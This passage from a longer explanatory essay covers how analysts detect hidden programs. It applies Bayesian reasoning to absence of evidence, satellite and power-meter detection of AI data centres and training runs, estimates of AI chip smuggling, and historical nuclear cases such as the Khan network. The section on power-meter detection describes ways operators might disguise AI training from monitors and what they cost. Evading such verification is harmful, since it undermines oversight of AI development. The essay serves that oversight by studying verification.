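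The three psychologists gave 72 students short arguments about four kinds of record, including both of these. Overall, the students rightly found silence less convincing than a positive statement. In the treaty example, some students read that a secret treaty did not exist because newspapers had not reported it, and others read that it did exist because newspapers had not denied it. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, though groups of about eighteen students may have been too small to reveal a modest difference. Still, when a record is that patchy, people may accept silence as support for whichever conclusion they are given.

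### Earl Warren's testimony

On 21 February 1942, two days after President Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment of Japanese Americans, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. A questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage or espionage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed that saboteurs were waiting to strike at a planned time, as Japan had at Pearl Harbor, and that the lack of sabotage was giving Americans a false sense of security.

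The psychologist Robyn Dawes used the exchange as an example of fitting evidence to a theory after the fact. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the website Read the Sequences, quotes his account and explains the error. Saboteurs might well wait, but quiet is even more likely if there are no saboteurs. Suppose a secret network had a 90% chance of staying quiet for the eleven weeks since Pearl Harbor, and that quiet was practically certain without one. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9, which makes the quiet weak evidence against the network. That evidence would grow stronger with time. If the network had the same chance of staying quiet through each further eleven weeks, the ratio after a year would be about 0.6.

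Warren's mistake breaks a general rule. The probability that an analyst holds before a search must equal the average of the probabilities that the analyst would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely those results are:

**P(program) = P(trace) × P(program, given a trace) + P(no trace) × P(program, given no trace)**

In the example with an 80% detection probability, the search finds a trace 9.8% of the time and nothing 90.2% of the time. The probability of a program is 82% in the first case and 2.2% in the second. The weighted average is 0.098 × 0.82 + 0.902 × 0.022, or 10%, the same as before the search. Because the average must equal the original probability, if finding a trace would make a program more likely, finding none must make it less likely. An act of sabotage would surely have strengthened Warren's suspicions, so the lack of any should have weakened them a little.

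The absence of a trace can support the theory that a hidden program exists, but only if finding the trace would count against that theory. This happens when a program would suppress something that would otherwise be there, as when American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission. To argue this way, Warren would have needed some reason to expect sabotage from a population with no secret network, and to think that a network had stopped it. A burning factory would then have counted as evidence that no network existed, and he seems unlikely to have accepted that.

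### What a theory of concealment can claim

When a search finds nothing, any program that does exist is more likely to be well hidden, which is why Warren's argument is tempting. If the prior is again 10%, and a program is equally likely to be well hidden (20% chance of detection) or badly hidden (80%), each version starts with a probability of 5%. After the search finds nothing, the probability of a badly hidden program falls to 1.1% and that of a well-hidden one to 4.2%.

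If there is a program, the chance that it is well hidden has therefore risen from 50% to 80%. The chance that there is a program at all has dropped from 10% to 5.4%, and the chance that there is a well-hidden one has dropped slightly, from 5% to about 4.3%. The rise to 80% is easy to mistake for a rise in the chance of a program.

So someone who suspects concealment can fairly say that finding nothing is weaker evidence against a hidden program than against an unhidden one. In the extreme case, the program is so well hidden that no search could ever find a trace. Its likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.98, because a search of an innocent site would set off a false alarm 2% of the time and a search of this one never would. A failed search therefore raises the odds of such a program by about 2%, but no trace can ever support the theory. Perfect concealment is also difficult, so an analyst should give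 it a small prior from the start instead of adding it after a search has failed.

Hiding a program can leave traces of its own, such as a buried power line or a roof with no purpose. Such a trace counts as a finding, and its weight as evidence depends on how often innocent sites have the same feature. If a good search finds no such traces, a theory that predicts them becomes slightly less likely.

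### Beijing Military City

A recent argument about Chinese AI is an example where nobody yet knows the answer. NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* summarises a Financial Times report, based on American intelligence, about a 1,500-acre construction site 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. Work began in mid-2024, and satellite images show deep holes. Military analysts cited by Asia Times think the site will contain fortified bunkers to protect China's military leaders from missiles.

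Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that Beijing Military City might also hide a data centre for training artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and edits the China-Russia Report, a newsletter that occasionally covers AI, according to its *Why subscribe?* page. The piece seems to have appeared there first. It refers to a podcast interview, probably War on the Rocks' *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?*, which was released on 14 August 2025, so the piece probably dates from about then or a little later.

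Webster mostly argues that the site would be suitable. A command centre explains the heavy security, and satellites cannot see underground. A nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. The site also has plenty of room to keep all the chips in one place, which works best for training. Webster reports finding no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there in what he calls a "preliminary, non-specialist review", but adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal any evidence.

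Webster does not repeat Warren's mistake, because he does not treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the data centre exists. His remark about concealment is a fair reason not to make much of a quick review that found nothing. But it only justifies lowering the probability of a data centre by less, and the probability should still fall. If the review had a 20% chance of spotting a real data centre and a 2% false-alarm rate, someone who began with a probability of 2% should now be at about 1.6%.

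The positive evidence does not offset this. A fortified headquarters would also have guards, deep excavations and a great deal of land, so these features are about as likely with or without a data centre (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Webster also seems mistaken in comparing the site's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for the campus Meta is building in Louisiana. The 92 acres is the campus's announced floor area, four million square feet. Its land covers about 2,250 acres, so Beijing Military City is the smaller site.

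Nobody has ruled out the idea for this site or for many other large military sites in China. If a better search of this site also found nothing, that could be stronger evidence that nothing is there. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to study a campus in Inner Mongolia, and estimated that its AI computers could draw up to 286 megawatts. Huawei was not hiding that campus, so their success does not show how likely a search is to find a buried one. But Webster's idea involves hundreds of thousands of chips or more. Even 100,000 would need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and an underground site would still have to bring in that power and get rid of the heat.

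## Buildings, electricity, heat and emissions

A physical trace is useful only if somebody has an instrument in the right place when it appears. The United States began building such instruments in the 1940s to detect foreign nuclear work. Researchers now use satellite images to estimate the size of AI data centres, partly by counting their cooling fans.

### Air sampling and the first Soviet bomb

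On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter paper to catch dust. One sheet, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave a reading of 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. The Air Force's detection unit treated anything above 50 as an alert. This was its 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on the case.

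After 111 false alarms, the unit had little reason to think that this alert meant a bomb. The official forecast also made a bomb seem unlikely. In a 1966 article for a classified CIA journal, Northrup and Rock recall that a chart left over from Friday's briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test.

The unit used alerts only to decide when to investigate further. A second sheet from the same plane measured 153 counts a minute, and the Air Force sent up 92 special flights. By 16 September they had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. With that much material, chemists could measure the proportions of different radioactive elements. Splitting atoms produces a mixture of these elements, which decay at different speeds, so the proportions that remain show when the atoms split. The proportions indicated late August, and weather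 records showed that the air had been over Asia at about the same time. American and British laboratories agreed that the debris came from a bomb, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Scientists later extracted plutonium from rainwater in Alaska and found that its composition fitted an explosion better than a reactor accident.

The United States also had networks that listened for sound waves and earth tremors, but neither detected the test at first, so these networks alone would not have alerted analysts. When analysts went back over the sound records, they found weak signals at two stations. From these, they located the test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and estimated its yield at about 20 kilotons.

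The timing was also lucky, because the sampling flights had become routine only that spring and Soviet leaders did not know about them. If the test had happened a year earlier, probably nobody would have been in position to collect the debris.

Thirty years later, on 22 September 1979, an American satellite recorded a far more striking signal, a double flash of light over the South Atlantic. More than forty earlier flashes of this kind had come from nuclear tests. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, recounts that a presidential panel thought an object had probably hit the satellite, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and analysts at several nuclear laboratories disagreed. The intelligence agencies have never settled the matter. Although the 1949 alert came from a system that had been wrong 111 times, analysts could collect more debris and send it to several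 laboratories, whereas they could not measure the 1979 flash again.

### Sampling near a plant

Plants that make bomb material release much less than a nuclear explosion does, so how far away they can be detected depends heavily on the process. The National Academies describe a 1999 study in which an IAEA group estimated that a sampling station more than 100 kilometres downwind of a small plutonium-extraction plant could detect its krypton-85 in stable weather, with few false alarms. In a million-square-kilometre area of the Middle East, a network of 26 stations would probably detect such a plant anywhere in the parts best able to support one.

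The same network would be almost useless for detecting centrifuge plants. A plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at 1 gram, the 26 stations would cover only a tiny fraction of the area.

The krypton estimate is also uncertain because the group scaled it down from the emissions of Sellafield, a known British plant, and a secret plant might release much more or much less. Civil nuclear plants nearby would add to the background and make a secret one harder to detect.

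Inspectors who can enter a building have a much better method. They wipe filter paper over a wall or the inside of a tank, and a laboratory analyses single particles from it. The proportions of uranium isotopes show whether the uranium is enriched and how highly. Plutonium particles can show roughly when the plutonium was extracted from the fuel. IAEA inspectors found plutonium particles in a North Korean plant this way, and highly enriched uranium in an Iranian centrifuge plant. The National Academies think such samples would very probably reveal any significant undeclared enrichment or plutonium extraction at a site that inspectors visit.

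Swipe sampling can't find a plant that nobody has thought to visit. A particle of enriched material shows that the material was in the building, but it doesn't prove that anyone enriched it there, because equipment can carry particles from one place to another.

### From cooling fans to chips

Analysts look at an AI data centre's cooling equipment because the centre releases nothing as distinctive as krypton-85. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI gives the fullest public account of this method in its *Methodology*, which describes how the institute compiles its database of AI data centres.

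The work usually starts with a tip. After learning from the New York Times about Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers scanned satellite images of Madison County and noticed a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already identified a similar Amazon site in Indiana. From above, a data centre can resemble a warehouse or factory, so they look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

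Permits add details that images lack. Backup generators usually run on diesel, so an American builder normally needs an air-quality permit for them. The permit lists the number of generators and their capacity, which often indicates the site's peak power. But many of the largest sites now have much less backup than they would need to run at full power, and builders sometimes change their plans after filing.

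To estimate power, the researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the capacity of a unit varies with its fans and floor space. They then use two formulas:

**power of the computers = number of cooling units × capacity of each / cooling overhead**

**number of chips = power of the computers / (power of one chip × server overheads)**

The cooling overhead covers heat from lighting and power supplies. The server overheads cover electricity used by memory, networking and other processors. Suppose a site has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. The computers then draw 100 megawatts. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the server overheads come to 1.74, a figure Epoch AI often uses, the site has about 57,000 chips.

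That figure could be far off because a picture shows how wide a fan is but not how fast it turns, and the same unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how its operators run it. Manufacturers' data suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate, which in this example means 29,000 to 115,000 chips.

The errors found so far are smaller. In two cases the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimate was almost exactly right. In others they had a separate estimate, and the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted the model to fit these cases after larger errors early on, so it may do worse at new sites. They estimate that four in five of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

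One of the accurate cases was a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The model estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost the same as the figure in a permit. This was a good test of the fan-counting but not of the later steps. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computers in each of the site's three finished buildings at only 79 megawatts, so a building's cooling capacity can be much higher than the power of its computers.

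Estimating the chips is harder still, because the researchers usually have to infer which type a building contains from what its owner had bought by the time it opened. They express the result in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. At Omaha, they estimate 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first building and 111,000 for the third, although both have the same estimated power. The difference comes from assuming that the newer building has newer chips, which satellite images cannot confirm.

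Analysts can also misidentify the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the Epoch AI researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because the number was implausible for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that gave a believable number might have gone unnoticed. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

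The best way to reduce uncertainty in a power estimate is to use more sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, researchers had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

### What images show best

Satellite images are most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives the example of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Before the roof goes on, images may also show where the rows of computers will stand.

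Images can also show that an operator has exceeded a permit. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre. By April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35. An analyst who relied on the permits would have seriously underestimated the site's power supply.

Once a data centre is running, little changes on the outside apart from the cars in the car park. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) similarly concludes that outsiders could spot data centres on the seabed much more easily during construction and maintenance than in operation. Better heat sensors may help on land. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be enough to show useful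 detail at a data centre.

Even a perfect image shows a building far better than it shows what the building is for or who uses it. The Epoch AI entry for Omaha gives construction dates for each building but lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the contracts are often secret. If several companies share a site, nothing on the roof shows how much each of them uses.

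American analysts had the same difficulty with South Africa's nuclear program. They knew about its enrichment plant at Valindaba because the government had announced it. Richelson shows that in March 1975, almost five years after South Africa first claimed to have a new enrichment process, the CIA still did not know exactly how it worked. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and an American satellite confirmed them. The images could not show whether South Africa had a bomb to test, and in the 1980s the United States still did not know how far the program had got, even after South Africa had begun producing weapons.

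### How small a data centre can be and still be found

Public lists miss many data centres that nobody is hiding. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's database covered 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the coverage at 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. If a large data centre has a 46% chance of being listed, its absence from the list multiplies the odds that it exists by about 0.54. For a site that somebody is hiding, the multiplier should be much closer to 1.

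Detection becomes much harder as a site shrinks. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, examines this for sites ranging from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. The table gives their main findings, with the power of the largest site scaled up from their figure for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | If nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
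| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Practically indistinguishable |

If an operator is hiding the site, they think nobody can rule out even one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

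At the bottom of the table, the false-alarm rate is so high that the trace is almost worthless as evidence. About 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units of the kind that could cool 100 H100-equivalents. Even if every cluster of that size had them, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.43, or about 2.3.

Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents are harder to find because there are so many commercial buildings to rule out. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, so a chiller plant could have a likelihood ratio as high as 33. But if a country had two million commercial buildings, and ten contained hidden clusters with chillers, about 60,000 buildings without clusters would have chillers too. An investigator would have to check about 6,000 buildings for each cluster.

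Electricity records can fail to distinguish a data centre from other users. A data centre's demand is unusually steady day and night, which helps to separate it from offices, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt cluster.

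### One small classifier study

The claim that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends largely on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that picks out data centres in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. The sample included only four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

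Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A method that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The paper does not report how many larger sites were in the sample, and without that number, finding all of them means little. If there were twenty, a method that misses one large site in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

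The sample also cannot show the size at which detection starts to fail. The classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, but the largest of them was 3.2 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere between those two figures, or the failures could have had more to do with those four buildings than with their size. Anyone searching a whole country would also need to know how often the classifier mistakes a warehouse for a data centre.

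Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis and sets no lower limit on what is detectable, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Their engineering argument about cooling equipment makes it plausible that detection gets much harder somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the classifier adds little support to that argument, and 10 megawatts is not an established boundary.

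### Detecting training with a power meter

Outsiders who have found a data centre may want to know whether its computers are training a new model or answering users' questions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether power-meter readings could be used to distinguish the two. The meter would be outside the operator's control, for example on the cable that supplies the building. The method therefore applies to known data centres where outsiders have the right to install equipment.

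In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and exchange results about once a second. Power use drops by about 30% during each exchange. Answering users' requests normally produces no such rhythm, because the requests arrive irregularly. The training rhythm is not perfectly steady, because one slow or overheated chip can hold up all the others.

The researchers' program therefore follows the rhythm as its tempo changes, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each possible tempo stands out in each frame. It then finds the sequence of tempos with the highest score:

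**score = average over frames of (strength of the tempo − penalty for changing tempo)**

The penalty stops the program from jumping between random peaks. If the score passes a threshold, the program reports training. The researchers set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of simulated records from data centres mainly answering users' questions.

In tests on 200 simulated records of each kind, the program detected every training run whose tempo drifted moderately and 96% of those whose tempo drifted a lot. A simpler test that looks for a fixed tempo detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of moderately drifting ones. A meter taking two readings a second was enough, but at one reading a second detection fell to 33%.

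A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a whole day, so that the chance of wrongly flagging a data centre stays at about one in a thousand.

They then tried eight ways an operator might disguise training, most of which barely worked. The most effective one hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. Almost all of the other 13% would have gone undetected however long the test continued.

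In small experiments, the two most effective ways of disguising training required 93% and 267% more computation to train a model to the same standard. The one that needed 93% more was also the more effective of the two, so a competent operator would choose it, and careful tuning cut the extra computation to 81%. A company would hate to spend nearly twice as much on training, but a state with chips to spare might accept it. The experiments used a model with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), tiny by current standards, so the extra computation for a large model could be quite different.

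False alarms from other cyclical work are a more serious problem. The researchers simulated five loads that follow a similar cycle without training a model, including a non-AI program running in a loop, user requests arriving at regular intervals, and a fault-free power controller switching up and down. Three detection rules each classified at least 97% of these records as training. The likelihood ratio for such loads is about 1, and a more sensitive meter would not help if the pattern of power use is the same.

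How much this matters depends on how common such loads are in real data centres, which nobody has measured. If one innocent data centre in ten had one running, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to nearly 11%, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm would fall from 96 to about 9. An inspector could reduce the problem by listing each building's known cycles in advance, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known noise from their instruments.

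All of these power records came from a computer model. The half that simulates training draws on published measurements, but the researchers designed the other half themselves and have not checked it against real data centres. An experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, which they cite, provides some support from real hardware. It used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. A probe that close to the chip picks up far more detail than a meter on the building's supply, so the result does not show that the meter would work as well.

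An agreement might also allow some training, such as small adjustments to existing models. Those runs have a rhythm too, and an inspector cannot use this method to determine whether the run behind an alarm is small enough to be legal.

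## Purchases, shipments and money

Whoever builds a hidden plant or data centre has to buy most of what goes into it, and the sales often leave records before there is anything for a satellite to photograph. Analysts use these records in two ways. In *transaction tracing*, they follow particular goods from seller to buyer through customs data, company registers, contracts and court files. In a *material balance*, they estimate how much manufacturers have produced, subtract what they can locate, and treat the difference as an upper limit on what anyone could be hiding. Tracing can identify a buyer, but only in the deals that somebody finds, while a balance covers every deal but doesn't show where the missing goods went.

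### Following a shipment

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips and, with some exceptions, has refused licences for China. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looks for chips that reach China despite these controls. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often listed in a few lines of a large order for many products. One state institute bought four for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

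Contracts identify the buyer, but finding the shipping route and the people behind it requires other records. C4ADS's fuller September report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), adds trade data showing 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also examined corporate records for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found owners who may have ties to China.

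Reviewing procurement documents is slow, and C4ADS went through more than 100,000 of them for a New York Times investigation. The method also counts only the chips that a document mentions, so it may miss a sale if the seller writes "servers" on the form. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers another opportunity and adds to the records an investigator has to find.

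### Balancing the books

A material balance is a subtraction:

**unaccounted for = produced − located**

For AI chips, *How to Catch a GPU* takes its figures from Epoch AI:

| | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to Chinese owners as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |

About 4.5 million chips therefore have no named owner, but few of their owners are likely to be hiding. The Chinese group consists of chips sold through official channels, including those made by Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the other owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that want their own computers, and scientific laboratories. Most of them are missing from the list only because nobody has published a full breakdown of smaller customers. Tesla, for example, has publicly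 reported owning computers equivalent to 120,000 H100 chips, but Epoch AI's charts still put it under "Other".

"Traced" is also a generous word for the 15.7 million, because for most of those chips the owner is an inference from sales figures and company statements. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates divide that half among the customers, with Microsoft at about 21% of the total. Large customers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of the revenue. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the correction is:

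**chips per dollar, compared with the average buyer = (1 − h × d) / (1 − d)**

Buyers who make up half the market and get a 10% discount receive about 6% more chips than their spending suggests (0.95 / 0.90). Epoch AI can check some of its results. Its chip count for the cloud company CoreWeave implies revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion.

A small percentage error in a large total can cause a large error in the number of chips unaccounted for. If the production figure were 5% too low, another million chips would be unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the same number, out of the current 4.5 million, will remain untraced after researchers have traced what they can. That prediction is reasonable, but nobody has done the tracing, so the present figures put the upper limit on chips with hidden owners at 4.5 million.

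The limit also does not apply to hidden uses of located chips. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A secret project on Microsoft's computers would therefore use chips that the balance counts as located. Chips in the accounts may also not be running yet, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not be working in a data centre until months later.

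Feldgoise and his colleagues examined ways to check where chips are and found that the most cost-effective was to time signals between a chip and trusted servers. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is close to the server. A regulator could then compare this result with where the chip is supposed to be.

### From known smuggling to total smuggling

Smuggled chips are probably in the "Other" row, because somebody outside China bought them first. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025. It adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege went to China or disappeared, which total the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s.

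Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that figure. The larger involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The other case is itself a small material balance. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it surveyed Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

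The total is often described as a minimum, and Feldgoise treats it as one, but it isn't quite that. The Supermicro indictment says explicitly only that $510 million of servers reached China, and Megaspeed's missing chips may be somewhere else entirely. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. It then takes off roughly another fifth for allegations that are false or exaggerated, and allows for the cases that nobody has found:

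**total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected**

Using the middle of each range, about 150,000 of the 282,000 remain after the discounts. If investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, as Epoch AI's central assumption holds, the total is about 600,000. It is 1.5 million if they have detected 10%, and under 200,000 if they have detected 80%. The full model repeatedly draws random values for every input, and its median is slightly lower, at 530,000.

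The detection rate is the assumption that matters most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. It argues that chip smugglers are easier to detect than some other smugglers, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals. That seems right, but the Supermicro indictment alone doubled the amount of alleged smuggling, so the share detected may depend mainly on whether investigators have found the two or three largest schemes.

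Epoch AI's other estimate is based on vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal and brokers advertise for customers. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. The model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it puts at between 204 and 12,000. At 1,600 chips each, 75 vendors would sell 120,000 a year. The model then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a broker.

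| H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The low end of the combined range is higher than that of either model's range, because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, and the two draws are seldom both unusually low. This is justified only if the two models' errors are largely unrelated. Some cases appear in both models, and the same reporters supplied much of the evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

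Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended that estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and its usual range of sales per vendor from the Center.

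Kondi's totals are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, $13.4 million would buy about 430 chips. Adding the universities' 56 gives fewer than 500, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's 466,000 (which come to 660,000 H100-equivalents because many are newer and faster than an H100). The two results are compatible because Kondi counts only chips that the documents mention, covers about six months of contracts, and says the findings almost certainly understate the total. The gap between them shows that public records capture little of the trade, even when specialists search them.

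If the median is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity. That would matter for estimating what Chinese companies can do, but it is poor evidence of a secret AI program. One broker's $120 million order, for example, was for a maker of electrical appliances.

### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, built a network of suppliers to buy centrifuge parts for Pakistan, then used it to sell the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya's order was the most ambitious. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), it was for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. The network had many of these parts made at a factory in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai.

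American and British intelligence spent years getting inside the network. Tobey (2017) writes in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that stopping the first suspicious shipment would have ended their access and left most of the network intact, but every shipment they let through might help somebody build a bomb. In the autumn of 2003 they learned that centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya aboard a German-flagged ship, the BBC China. The authorities diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy and removed five containers holding thousands of parts. The manifest listed them as "used machine parts", so someone reading customs data would have had little reason to pick out those containers. The officials at Taranto, however, reportedly gave the captain the container numbers.

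Libya had approached Britain about its weapons that March, but refused to let anyone verify what it had. Days after the seizure, a British officer showed the Libyans the evidence, and they let in a team of experts later in October. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The seizure also led investigators to another supplier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, a raid in Johannesburg uncovered a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges.

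The inspections that followed allowed a rare comparison between what analysts had inferred from purchases and what a country had. *Case Study: Libya*, by a presidential commission, found that the agencies had been largely right about which nuclear equipment and material Libya had obtained, but much less accurate about what Libya could do with it. In 2001 they judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007. The inspections showed that this date was unrealistic and that much of Khan's equipment had barely been unpacked.

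The commission blamed a habit of treating purchases as capabilities. Analysts did this because they received a lot of intelligence about what Libya bought and little about whether its engineers could make it work. They made a similar mistake when they estimated Libya's chemical weapons from its production capacity and access to ingredients. Their estimates allowed for up to about 100 tonnes of mustard agent, and Libya declared about 24.

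Even the money was hard to trace. The CIA had informants inside the network and believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When its officers mentioned this, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.

### Why imports can mislead

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War assessments by American, British and German intelligence agencies. He reports in Good Authority that they were typically less accurate about nuclear programs that relied heavily on imports, even though every foreign supplier is a possible source. British and American agencies had watched Khan himself seek equipment for Pakistan, but still underestimated how fast Pakistan was progressing.

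Confusing purchases with capability explains some of this, but it should make analysts overestimate a program, as they did in Libya. Underestimates were far more common in Bollfrass's records, perhaps because imports let a country skip stages that analysts expect to take years. Before 1999, American analysts thought Libya couldn't build a working weapon because it had little advanced industry and few trained scientists. Their reasoning would have been sound if Libya had needed to make its own centrifuges, but Khan was offering to supply a whole plant. When analysts learned of foreign help, they moved the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007, and so went from underestimating the program to overestimating it.

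Analysts may also see only some of a program's purchases. Iraq split its orders among many firms, so no single supplier could tell how much Iraq was buying in total. Countries that import a lot may also differ in other ways, such as working harder to deceive, so the imports themselves may not be the cause. Bollfrass's finding concerns the accuracy of the whole assessment, so it does not mean that analysts who saw an import would have been more accurate without seeing it.

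### Goods with an innocent use

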